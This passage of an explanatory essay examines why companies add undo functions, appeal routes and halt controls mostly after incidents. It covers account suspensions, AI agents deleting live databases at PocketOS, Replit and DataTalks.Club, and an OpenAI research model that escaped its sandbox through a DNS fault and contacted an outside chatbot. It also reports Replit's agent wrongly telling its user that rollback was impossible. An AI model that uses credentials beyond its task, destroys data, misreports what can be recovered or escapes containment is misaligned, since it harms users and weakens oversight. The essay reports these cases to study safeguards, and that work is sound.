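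Google's SMS check is also automatic, but it can correct an error because it adds new evidence that the person trying to get in has the owner's phone. Neither Meta's paid support nor Google's checkbox form seems to have given users a useful way to add evidence.

Users often can't tell whether a person or software decided their appeal. Madbaron was sure nobody had looked at the case, but OpenAI's employee said that people had reviewed it manually. A rejection after one minute suggests software, or a reviewer who read very little. Companies could state in each decision whether a person made it and what information they considered.

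*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok. They worked or took part in activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQIA+ self-expression. The study found that they experienced automated appeals as opaque and unfair, and that transgender users and sex workers faced particularly large barriers. It likens the system to an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge".

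Are's study also found that weaknesses in the appeals process left room for fraud and scams. WMAR-2 News mentions one such scam, in which people charge a fee and promise to restore a disabled account. When people can't use the official route, some turn to these scammers. Because Are interviewed people who had been through removals, the study can't show how often appeals fail, and some of the removals may have followed the platforms' rules. It does show that a platform can offer appeals that people can't use.

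### Comparing the cases

| Case | What triggered the action | Route that existed before | What the company added | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal, from 2000 | Payments linked to suspected fraud | Email, phone, individual arbitration | Set procedures for limiting accounts and returning money | More than three years to the agreement |
| Antigravity, February 2026 | Use of outside tools, mostly against the terms | A support contact in the error message | Recertification form and automated unban | About two weeks to the first notice |
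| Google, November 2026 | False signs of hijacking or abuse | Appeals, with SMS checks for some people | SMS checks for more people | Two days to the announcement |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A fault that OpenAI did not explain | Appeals and a bulk restore | No known new route | Access restored in under six hours |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Alleged child exploitation or fraud | Mostly automated appeals, paid support | Updated AI-powered recovery process | Unclear |

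PayPal comes closest to fitting the claim that startups build ways to reverse decisions only after a serious incident, but its customers could already write in or go to arbitration, though this did them little good. The large companies all had some appeal route before their incidents and mostly repaired or extended it afterwards. OpenAI could already restore accounts in bulk, and the appeal route it offered in November was much the same as before.

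These cases also show that small staffs alone are a poor explanation. Google, Meta and OpenAI can all afford reviewers, though they have so many users that even a large team may have little time for each appeal. But a company that lays off moderators while it automates their work has chosen to have fewer of them. At all these companies, as at the young PayPal, the suspended person bears most of the harm from a mistake.

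A viral post changes this, because the mistake then damages the company's reputation. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial startup. Belo's chief technology officer complained on X that the only way to appeal was a Google form. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his post went viral. Noah waited a similar time. Two Instagram users in Baltimore got their accounts back after WMAR-2 News contacted Meta.

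In each of these cases, somebody at the company could override the suspension. An ordinary user who sends a good appeal and gets an automatic rejection may never reach that person. Publicity works as an unofficial appeal route, but mainly for people with many followers or a journalist's attention.

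## AI agents that delete data and the undo functions added afterwards

Publicity also helped PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database, and the company that hosted the data recovered it after PocketOS's founder complained on X.

A hosting company can manage without an undo function for years if deletions are rare and deliberate. In an invented example, if engineers' scripts send it 1,000 deletion commands a week and one in 100,000 hits the wrong target, a customer loses live data about once every two years. If agents raise the volume to 10,000 commands a week and get one in 10,000 wrong, a customer loses live data about once a week. Real agents act within seconds, use whatever credentials they find and sometimes mistake a live system for a test copy, all of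 which happened at PocketOS in one afternoon.

### The PocketOS deletion

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. The volume was on Railway, the hosting startup whose own account Google wrongly suspended a month later.

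To delete anything, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's identification number. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, and its backups seemed to be gone too.

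Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them.

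When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

Crane's customers were offline for less than 30 hours, but went without their recent data for more than two days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a list of incidents, describes a 30-hour outage. Crane had used that figure for the time he had spent waiting for an answer, and by then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

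### Where Crane's account and Railway's differ

Crane blames Railway even more than Cursor, writing that every Railway token gives unlimited access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that Crane's was the broadest kind and the process for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious. An older copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* supports Abdelwahab, because it describes project tokens limited to one environment, such as staging, within one project.

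Even so, a project token might not have saved the database. Crane wanted to manage web addresses, presumably live ones, so he would probably have needed a token for the live environment, and project tokens can delete volumes, as a user points out in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*. Crane therefore had a good point that no token could change addresses without also being able to delete data. Months earlier, in *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun had asked Railway for a read-only token, though that couldn't have changed addresses.

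They also disagree about the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Some copy must have survived, since Railway recovered the data. But a customer who had read the documentation would reasonably have concluded that none had.

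Railway's spokeswoman, Sarah Bedell, told Chandler (2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that the wait was long because a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the case. She said Railway resolved it after Crane contacted Cooper directly on X. If her account is right, PocketOS's customers spent Saturday reconstructing bookings that Railway could have restored.

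The agent's "confession" is the best-known part of the story but the weakest evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The guess about staging may be the right explanation, but an agent can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it. The incident does show that PocketOS's written safety rules didn't stop the agent. Crane rightly concludes that the token system and the API (the interface through which programs send commands) have to enforce the limits.

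### Why a delay made for people missed the agent

Railway already had an undo function for this mistake, but only in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. Deleting a volume was final until August 2025, when Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, 2025). Deletions through the API still took effect immediately.

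Railway's staff knew that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before 20:40 UTC on 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee explained the bypass and said the deletion was permanent. It is unclear whether Railway's disaster backups could have helped this customer too.

Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API. It announced the change in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May. Bedell told Chandler that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API without the delay. Bedell also said Railway had already been working on the improvements it was now discussing with Crane.

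The original design was reasonable for the users Railway had in mind. Someone deleting a volume in the dashboard can click the wrong thing, so the website asks for confirmation and Railway emails a link to restore the volume. Programs that use the API are mostly scripts, and an engineer decides in advance what a script will delete. If the API asked for confirmation, a script running unattended would get stuck.

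An agent bypasses the website, as a script does, but chooses its target as it goes along, as a person does. It can therefore make the same mistakes as a person without seeing the website's warnings. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

An agent that can send a deletion command can also send a "yes", so adding a confirmation question to the API wouldn't solve this. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent to someone's phone. A delay is easier to add because it works no matter who sent the command, and most scripts would run as before. Railway could probably have extended the delay to the API in August 2025 at little extra cost, by storing each deleted volume for two more days.

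Crane also criticises Railway for promoting its MCP server, a connection designed for AI agents, the day before the deletion, but his agent didn't use that server. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" when using the server because it has only a fixed set of tools. That is too optimistic, because an agent that finds a token on the computer can bypass the server and send commands straight to the API, as Crane's did.

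### Replit's database deletion

Replit, a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want, had a working undo function in July 2025, but its agent told a customer that the function wouldn't work.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. After nine days of work on an app, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had given the agent 11 warnings in capital letters. The agent wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself anyway, and told Fortune that he would challenge such an answer next time.

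Replit (2025) had released "time travel" and previews of saved checkpoints in May. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. Lemkin therefore had a way to undo the deletion, but the agent's advice about it was unreliable because it had no access to that documentation.

The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the published app. Soon after the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presents the separation as a response to the backlash.

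Replit had already announced the feature on 15 May, two months before the deletion, according to a machine-written summary of its blog in Plushcap's *May 2025 Summaries* (2025). Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates the test release to 21 July, three days after Lemkin's post about the deletion. Three days is very little time to build such a feature, so the incident probably sped up the release.

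The smaller fixes came later. By 1 August the agent could read Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database screen made it easier to tell test data from live data. Replit released Plan mode in September, about seven weeks after the deletion. Plan mode is the change most likely to have resulted from the incident, but SaaStr points out that it doesn't truly enforce a freeze. The user is safe while planning, but once the agent starts building again, nothing forces it to obey an instruction to leave the code alone.

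### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's platform for online courses. Grigorev had no way of his own to undo the deletion, which became widely known in March. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev explains it more fully in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

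Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what exists, called a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began building a second copy. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

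Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop. Claude Code replaced the current file with it without his noticing, so Terraform's list now included the real platform. The agent then suggested that Terraform's "destroy" command would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This sounded logical to him, so he let the agent run it. The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with all the automatic backups he could see.

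Amazon, which hosted the platform, still had a copy that did not appear in Grigorev's account. He was lucky, because he hadn't known it existed. To get a faster reply, he upgraded to a support plan that now adds about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

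Grigorev calls the incident his own fault and made more thorough changes than Railway or Replit first announced. Chandler reports that none of these changes concerned the agent, but Grigorev writes that he no longer lets it run Terraform commands or write files. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

### What each fix would have changed

Some of these fixes prevent a deletion, while others only make recovery easier.

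| Fix | What it would have changed in that incident | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's 48-hour delay for API deletions | Crane, who noticed within minutes, could have restored the volume the same afternoon | PocketOS would still have been offline until he did |
| Replit's separate databases | The agent's commands would have reached only test data | The agent could still have deleted the test data |
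| Replit's documentation for its agent | The agent would probably have told Lemkin about rollback | The deletion would still have happened |
| Replit's planning mode | Lemkin could have discussed the app safely during the freeze | It would have helped only while he kept it switched on |
| Grigorev's shared state file | Terraform wouldn't have built the duplicates, so he would have had nothing to clean up | A mistaken "destroy" on another day |
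| Grigorev's deletion protection | Amazon would have refused to delete the database | An agent with enough permissions could switch the protection off first |
| Grigorev's separate, tested backups | He could have restored the database himself, probably within hours | Up to 21 hours of students' work, because the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m. |
| Grigorev running commands himself | The plan would have listed the real database among the items to delete | He might have approved it without reading closely |

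The last of these is less reliable than it sounds. Grigorev was watching when the agent proposed the destroy command and still let it run, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A delay doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when the command runs, but somebody has to notice the loss before the delay ends.

### What the fixes leave open

A 48-hour delay is too short to cover a weekend if an agent deletes a rarely used database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, because it ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. In May 2026 a Railway customer who had lost a live client's products, users and order history asked for help in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*. An employee replied that the 48 hours had passed and that Railway kept no copies beyond them. Google's longest common delay, 60 days, would cover most holidays.

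A delay also protects data only from the operations it covers. *Production Data Loss* by muckenhammer-create describes how a customer replaced a live volume on 7 May, less than a week after Railway's change. According to the reply, the grace period applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. As of August, Railway's documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that tries to fix a fault by wiping a volume could therefore cause the same data loss that Railway had just made reversible for deleted volumes.

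Railway has filled some of these gaps one at a time. According to a list of its releases, it added point-in-time recovery for Postgres on 15 May, which lets a customer return a database to a chosen earlier moment. In August, Railway (2026) added a way to restore storage buckets, which hold files.

Even a delayed deletion can be hard to reverse. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes a customer who accidentally deleted a volume of test data in July 2026 and tried to recover it with Railway's command-line tool. The tool reported that it had attached the volume to a service, but the customer couldn't open any of the files. Railway's support bot replied that a deleted volume is frozen during the 48-hour delay and should be restored through the link emailed to the workspace's administrators. By then the customer had given up on the data. Railway had extended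 the delay to deletions made by software, but the bot's instructions for reversing one still relied on a person reading email.

Railway has also begun to treat agents differently from people. According to Railway's reference for its command-line tool, the command that deletes a single file from a volume will not run for an AI agent. The command that deletes a whole volume has no such restriction, and has an option to skip the confirmation. This difference makes sense if customers have 48 hours to restore a volume but no similar way to restore a file. The restriction applies to only one command in one tool, so an agent could easily get around it by logging in to the server and deleting the file there, or by finding a token and using the API.

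The tokens haven't improved as much as the delay. In September, the user who complained about renaming volumes pointed out that a project token can delete a volume but not rename it. Anyone whose script has to rename a volume needs a broader token, and may then leave it on a computer where an agent can find it.

Replit's separation of test and live databases is incomplete, because publishing a new version of an app also applies changes in the test database's structure to the live one. Replit's documentation includes deleted tables and columns among these changes, so an agent's mistake in testing can still reach live data if nobody notices it before publishing. The customer can then restore the live database to any second in the past seven days by default, according to Replit's data recovery guide. But restoring also removes everything added since the chosen moment. If an app takes 50 paid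 orders an hour and its owner goes back six hours, 300 paid orders disappear from the database.

Delaying deletions does not help when the agent makes another kind of mistake, such as emailing the wrong price to 5,000 customers or sending a private file to a stranger. A company may be able to recover a payment to the wrong person only if that person cooperates.

Recovering deleted data doesn't undo everything that happened while it was missing. PocketOS's customers had been taking bookings in the old database since Saturday, so when Railway returned the deleted one, somebody presumably had to merge the two and check for cars booked twice.

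## Why a serious incident gets reversal built

Railway knew about the gap in its deletion delay when an earlier customer lost a volume, but closed it only after the PocketOS deletion made the news. The technical problem was the same both times, so Railway's different response probably comes from how companies decide what to work on.

### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how competent managers come to neglect preventive work. Repenning and Sterman studied more than a dozen cases over a decade, in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on improvement, and decays when they stop.

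Repenning and Sterman describe a loop they call the capability trap. Managers press people to work harder when output falls short of what they want. Once people have no spare time left, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because capability takes a while to decay. When it does decay, output falls short again and managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement.

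Suppose the marketplace's engineer works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them checking rules, testing backups and tidying logs. The founders want new features sooner, so the engineer drops those eight hours. The neglected rules then cause problems that take one hour to fix in the second week, two in the third and so on. Feature work stays above its old level of 32 hours a week until the ninth week. After three months the founders have gained 26 hours of feature work and could reasonably think the cut worked. The total gain doesn't disappear until week 17, when the engineer has only 24 hours left for features.

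Managers are also likely to misread the early gain. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, pressure produces six more productive hours per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and four from skipped improvement work, which the managers can't see. They credit their firmness with all six hours, three times its real effect. This part of the theory applies less to a startup, where a founder may sit next to the engineer and know what work is being skipped. A startup may also have no capability to lose, because it never built a reversal path.

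Getting out of the trap costs money before it saves any. At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme. Later, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58. A startup with nine months of cash would find it harder than a refinery to survive six months of higher costs.

The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened," came from an engineer at a car company. Companies tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects, and these people later promote others like themselves. In the marketplace, the founders might barely notice if an engineer used a bulk restore he had already built to reverse 5,000 wrong suspensions in a morning, but everyone would be grateful if he had no such tool and worked through the weekend to restore the accounts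 by hand.

Problems can therefore stay unsolved for years even when the solution is cheap. A team at the Lima refinery had known for eight years that the refinery was burning off butane, and how to stop it. When the team fixed the problem, the work took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year.

The evidence for the trap comes mostly from interviews and case studies, but one comparison also supports it. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at Du Pont plants that adopted a similar maintenance programme, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The adopters may have had better managers to begin with.

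### Near misses

A company could learn from its near misses, but people tend to count them as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert a failure. Managers with near misses got ratings similar to those of successful managers, and both differed significantly from the ratings of managers who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

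Suppose the marketplace releases four badly wrong rules a year, and there is an 80% chance that somebody happens to notice each one within minutes. The chance of catching the first three this way is 0.8³, or 51%. About half of companies in this position would therefore get through three bad rules unharmed and might conclude that their monitoring works. The fourth would still have a 20% chance of running for hours.

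Some near misses do lead to action, and Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) set out to explain when in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The marketplace's engineer could try to prevent this by writing down how many accounts the bad rule would have suspended if nobody had been at work. At 5,000 an hour, the total would have been 40,000 in an eight-hour night.

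### What failures teach, and for how long

NASA reacted differently to the same fault on two space shuttle flights. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA investigated very little because the mission succeeded. When foam loss destroyed Columbia in early 2003 and killed its crew of seven, a commission recommended 29 changes.

Madsen and Desai looked for this pattern in more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail than those that had had none. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from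 failure than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses rather than wait for big ones.

These percentages may not mean much. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) criticise the usual method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the number of successes and failures so far. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. When they applied the method to 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning, the results still indicated that failures made later failures less likely.

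Cutting the random series after every failure helps show why. Each piece is a run of successes ending in one failure, so failure appears to become more likely as successes add up. But the overall failure rate hasn't changed, so the estimates can only balance if each past failure appears to make another less likely. In their random data, results that should have been statistically significant 5% of the time were significant in nearly half of cases.

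Bennett and Snyder then used a better method on liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failed operations. In some versions of the analysis, a failure was associated with a higher chance of another. They did not redo the launch study, so its conclusion may still be right. The award committee quoted in Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) wrote that, unless researchers correct the flaw, qualitative studies are more informative than these large-sample studies. The qualitative studies mostly find that organisations seldom learn from failure.

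Companies may also learn and then forget. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, by Haunschild, Polidoro and David Chandler, examines 146 drug companies, 33% of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. According to Avnet's *Never Again…*, those with errors then applied for significantly fewer patents and tested drugs more, but the change did not last. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro explains that the press and public lose interest, while early success in preventing a similar failure makes the company feel safe. New products or cost cuts then seem more urgent.

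Flood insurance purchases show this fading more clearly. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked them across the United States through 643 large floods. The price of a policy doesn't depend on whether a home has flooded, so a rise in purchases after a flood mostly reflects a change in what people expect. The number of policies per person rose by up to 9% in flooded communities, then declined until the effect was undetectable after nine years. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about the odds. Gallagher suggests that people forget, or that they move away and newcomers don't know about the flood. Startups could lose the lesson in the same way when the engineers who repaired the damage leave.

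The effect lasts in some places. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large flood and found that the increase disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it, where buying insurance is entirely voluntary.

Homeowners have to renew flood insurance every year, and a company has to keep paying the people who read appeals or test backups. But a soft delete keeps working until somebody removes it, even if everyone has forgotten why it is there. If startups forget incidents as homeowners forget floods, the software they build after an incident should last longer than the jobs they create.

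### Spending before and after a breach

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, modelled how security spending related to the time healthcare organisations went without a breach. Their sample covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Spending before a breach was associated with fewer failures than spending in response to one, and was more cost-effective. The breaches that did happen were smaller and cost less to report to patients.

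This result conflicts with security models that favour waiting, which assume the defender notices each attack. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a simulation study, finds that companies which invest only after incidents can get stuck in a loop that keeps managers from seeing the risks. Similarly, a marketplace that doesn't check its suspensions sees few of its errors, so it has little reason to start checking.

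Kwon and Johnson's result is a correlation. A well-run hospital may both spend early and make fewer mistakes. The sample also included no startups. They found that early spending helped less when outside pressure forced it. Temple University suggests that organisations under such pressure may try to satisfy the requirement instead of analysing their own threats.

### What changes inside the company

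Before an incident, the marketplace's founders could only guess that one would cost them $160,000. Afterwards, they have records of the refunds and a list of the customers who left. They are also likely to think another incident is more probable, as Gallagher's homeowners apparently did. If they raise their estimate of the chance from 10% to 25%, the expected loss becomes $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 cost of the reversal path, even if the real risk hasn't changed.

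The engineer also does some of the work during the emergency, because repairing the damage requires a script that finds the affected accounts and restores them. Turning that script into a permanent tool may take a few days, compared with the two months the founders had refused to spend.

An incident also makes somebody responsible for building a way to reverse decisions. A missing undo function is easy to leave for later when building it is nobody's job. After Lemkin lost his database, Replit's chief executive announced the fixes himself, and engineers don't have to argue for time to work on something the chief executive has publicly promised. Business customers can ask what has changed before they renew a contract, as can investors before the next funding round. The engineer who builds the tool will also get credit for it, because people now know which failure it is meant to prevent.

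A serious incident gets reversal built only if the people who set priorities see it. Ninety-nine wrongful suspensions a day can do more harm in a year than one deleted database, but they produce no single bill, no meeting and no angry customer the founders know by name.

### Why fixes match the last failure

Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, use an older distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation takes immediate, local action to prevent a repeat of the accident, for example by enforcing an existing rule more strictly. In double-loop learning, it asks why people broke the rule, whether the rule was any good and what else might have caused the accident. These questions can threaten the people and structures in charge, and quick local fixes work well enough at first to make a wider review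 seem unnecessary.

Startups also have practical reasons to choose the local fix. After an incident, customers usually ask whether it can happen again. An engineer can answer by repeating the same steps in a test and showing that the data survives. Engineers can't write such a test for failures nobody has thought of, and a search for them could go on indefinitely.

The local fix may leave most of the risk in place. If ten commands can destroy a customer's data and an agent is equally likely to misuse any of them, a delay on one command removes only a tenth of the risk. Railway's delay didn't cover wiping a volume. Listing every command that destroys data would probably take an engineer an afternoon, so even a tiny company could manage this modest form of double-loop learning.

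### OpenAI's halt controls

Companies with far more money also add controls after failures, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July it had an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives this incident as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxes (closed test environments) to contain highly capable models.

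On 20 September another model, a research model in training, got out of its sandbox. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it used a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that it reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and shutting it down by hand took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

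OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It has also built a halt control called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before generating any output. Once someone stops a job, Control Room rejects its requests, so stopping it doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown command. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI may have begun this work before September, but the control addresses exactly what went wrong that day.

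A halt control stops further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Control Room can't take back a message a model has already sent to an outside chatbot. It would also have been too slow for PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds. It would help much more with a faulty suspension rule. At 5,000 suspensions an hour, the marketplace's bad rule would suspend 12,500 accounts in two and a half hours, but only about 49 if it were halted after 35 seconds, though someone would still have to reinstate them.

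### Testing the word "only"

The documented cases overrepresent companies that couldn't reverse their mistakes, and an invented example shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose 400 of 1,000 startups build a reversal path early, and 2% of these have a public incident, compared with 20% of the other 600. Eight early builders and 120 others would then have public incidents, so the others would make up about 94% of reported cases despite being only 60% of startups.

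Changing the share of early builders makes surprisingly little difference:

| Early builders among 1,000 startups | Their public incidents | Public incidents among the rest | Share of reported cases that involve late builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 180 | 99% |
| 400 | 8 | 120 | 94% |
| 800 | 16 | 40 | 71% |

If startups that build reversal early were a tenth as likely as the others to have a publicly reported incident, most reported cases would involve the others even if four in five startups built early. The tenfold difference is invented, and a smaller one would reduce the bias. But a list of incidents can't show how common early building is unless somebody also counts the startups that had none.

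Some late builders add a reversal path without having had an incident. In the example with 400 early builders, 480 startups build nothing early and have no public incident. If half of them later build a reversal path because a large customer asks for one or support staff are tired of small mistakes, that adds 240 startups to the 400. If all 120 startups with incidents also build one, the total is 760, and only 16% of those built it after a public incident.

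Some organisations build safeguards before a serious incident. Railway's dashboard had its 48-hour delay eight months before the PocketOS deletion, and Replit's customers could roll back a project before Lemkin lost his data. Those features may have followed smaller losses that never became public. Google introduced soft delete in response to many small accidents rather than one serious incident. Among larger organisations, some hospitals in Kwon and Johnson's sample spent on security before any breach. Du Pont began its maintenance programme after an internal study in 1991 found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the best companies in its industry, while its plants ran less reliably.

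Companies can also learn from another company's incident. Gallagher found that communities which hadn't flooded, but shared a television market with one that had, increased their insurance purchases by about a third as much as flooded communities. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history, so they evidently weren't judging how relevant the news was to them. Startups might react the same way to a widely shared story about a deleted database. If 30% of companies that suffer such a loss build an undo function, and 10% of those that read about it do, then an incident with one victim and 1,000 companies reading about it would lead to about 100 new undo functions, nearly all at companies that lost nothing.

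Roboflow, which makes tools for building image-recognition software, may be one of these readers. It announced *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) in May, the month after the PocketOS deletion. Deleting any of these used to be permanent, but deleted items now stay in a trash folder for 30 days, and customers can restore them from the dashboard, the API or the command line. Roboflow covered deletions made by software from the start, which Railway had failed to do in 2025.

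Roboflow announced the change without giving a reason or mentioning an incident. It may have read about PocketOS, lost a customer's project without any publicity, or reached an item that had been on its list for a year. Roboflow isn't a clear example of an early builder, because its product didn't have soft delete from the beginning. But no public failure is known to have led to the change, so a history of incidents would leave it out.

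## Where the law requires a way to contest automated decisions

Roboflow could choose when to add soft delete, but companies that make automated decisions about people often have less choice, because some laws require them to offer explanations, complaint procedures or human review even before anything has gone wrong. A startup's duties depend on where its users live, what its software decides and, under some laws, how many people it employs.

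### The Digital Services Act

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the broadest of these laws for account suspensions. It has applied in full since February 2024 and covers companies anywhere in the world that offer their services to people in the EU.

Article 17 applies to every hosting service, meaning any company that stores information for its users. A company that suspends an account over something the user posted must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user allegedly broke, any use of automation in the decision, and how to challenge it.

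The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes most spam. The honest T-shirt seller still has a right to reasons because she isn't a spammer, but the marketplace's software has classified her as one, so the company might send her none. The duty to give reasons also covers only information that users provide, so a suspension over a suspicious login, like Noah's at Google, may fall outside it.

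Article 20 goes further but applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the users learn of a decision. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the requirement to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". Platforms can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

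A platform may still let software sort complaints and suggest answers. The article sets no deadline in days and no minimum time a person must spend on a case. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion after ten seconds is probably not being diligent, but a user would find that hard to prove.

Some services fall only partly under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic, for example, reports on only some aspects of Claude.ai because it considers the rest outside the Act's scope. Someone who loses access to a private AI tool may therefore have weaker rights than someone who loses access to a social media account, even if their job depends on the tool.

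### What a 30-person startup has to do

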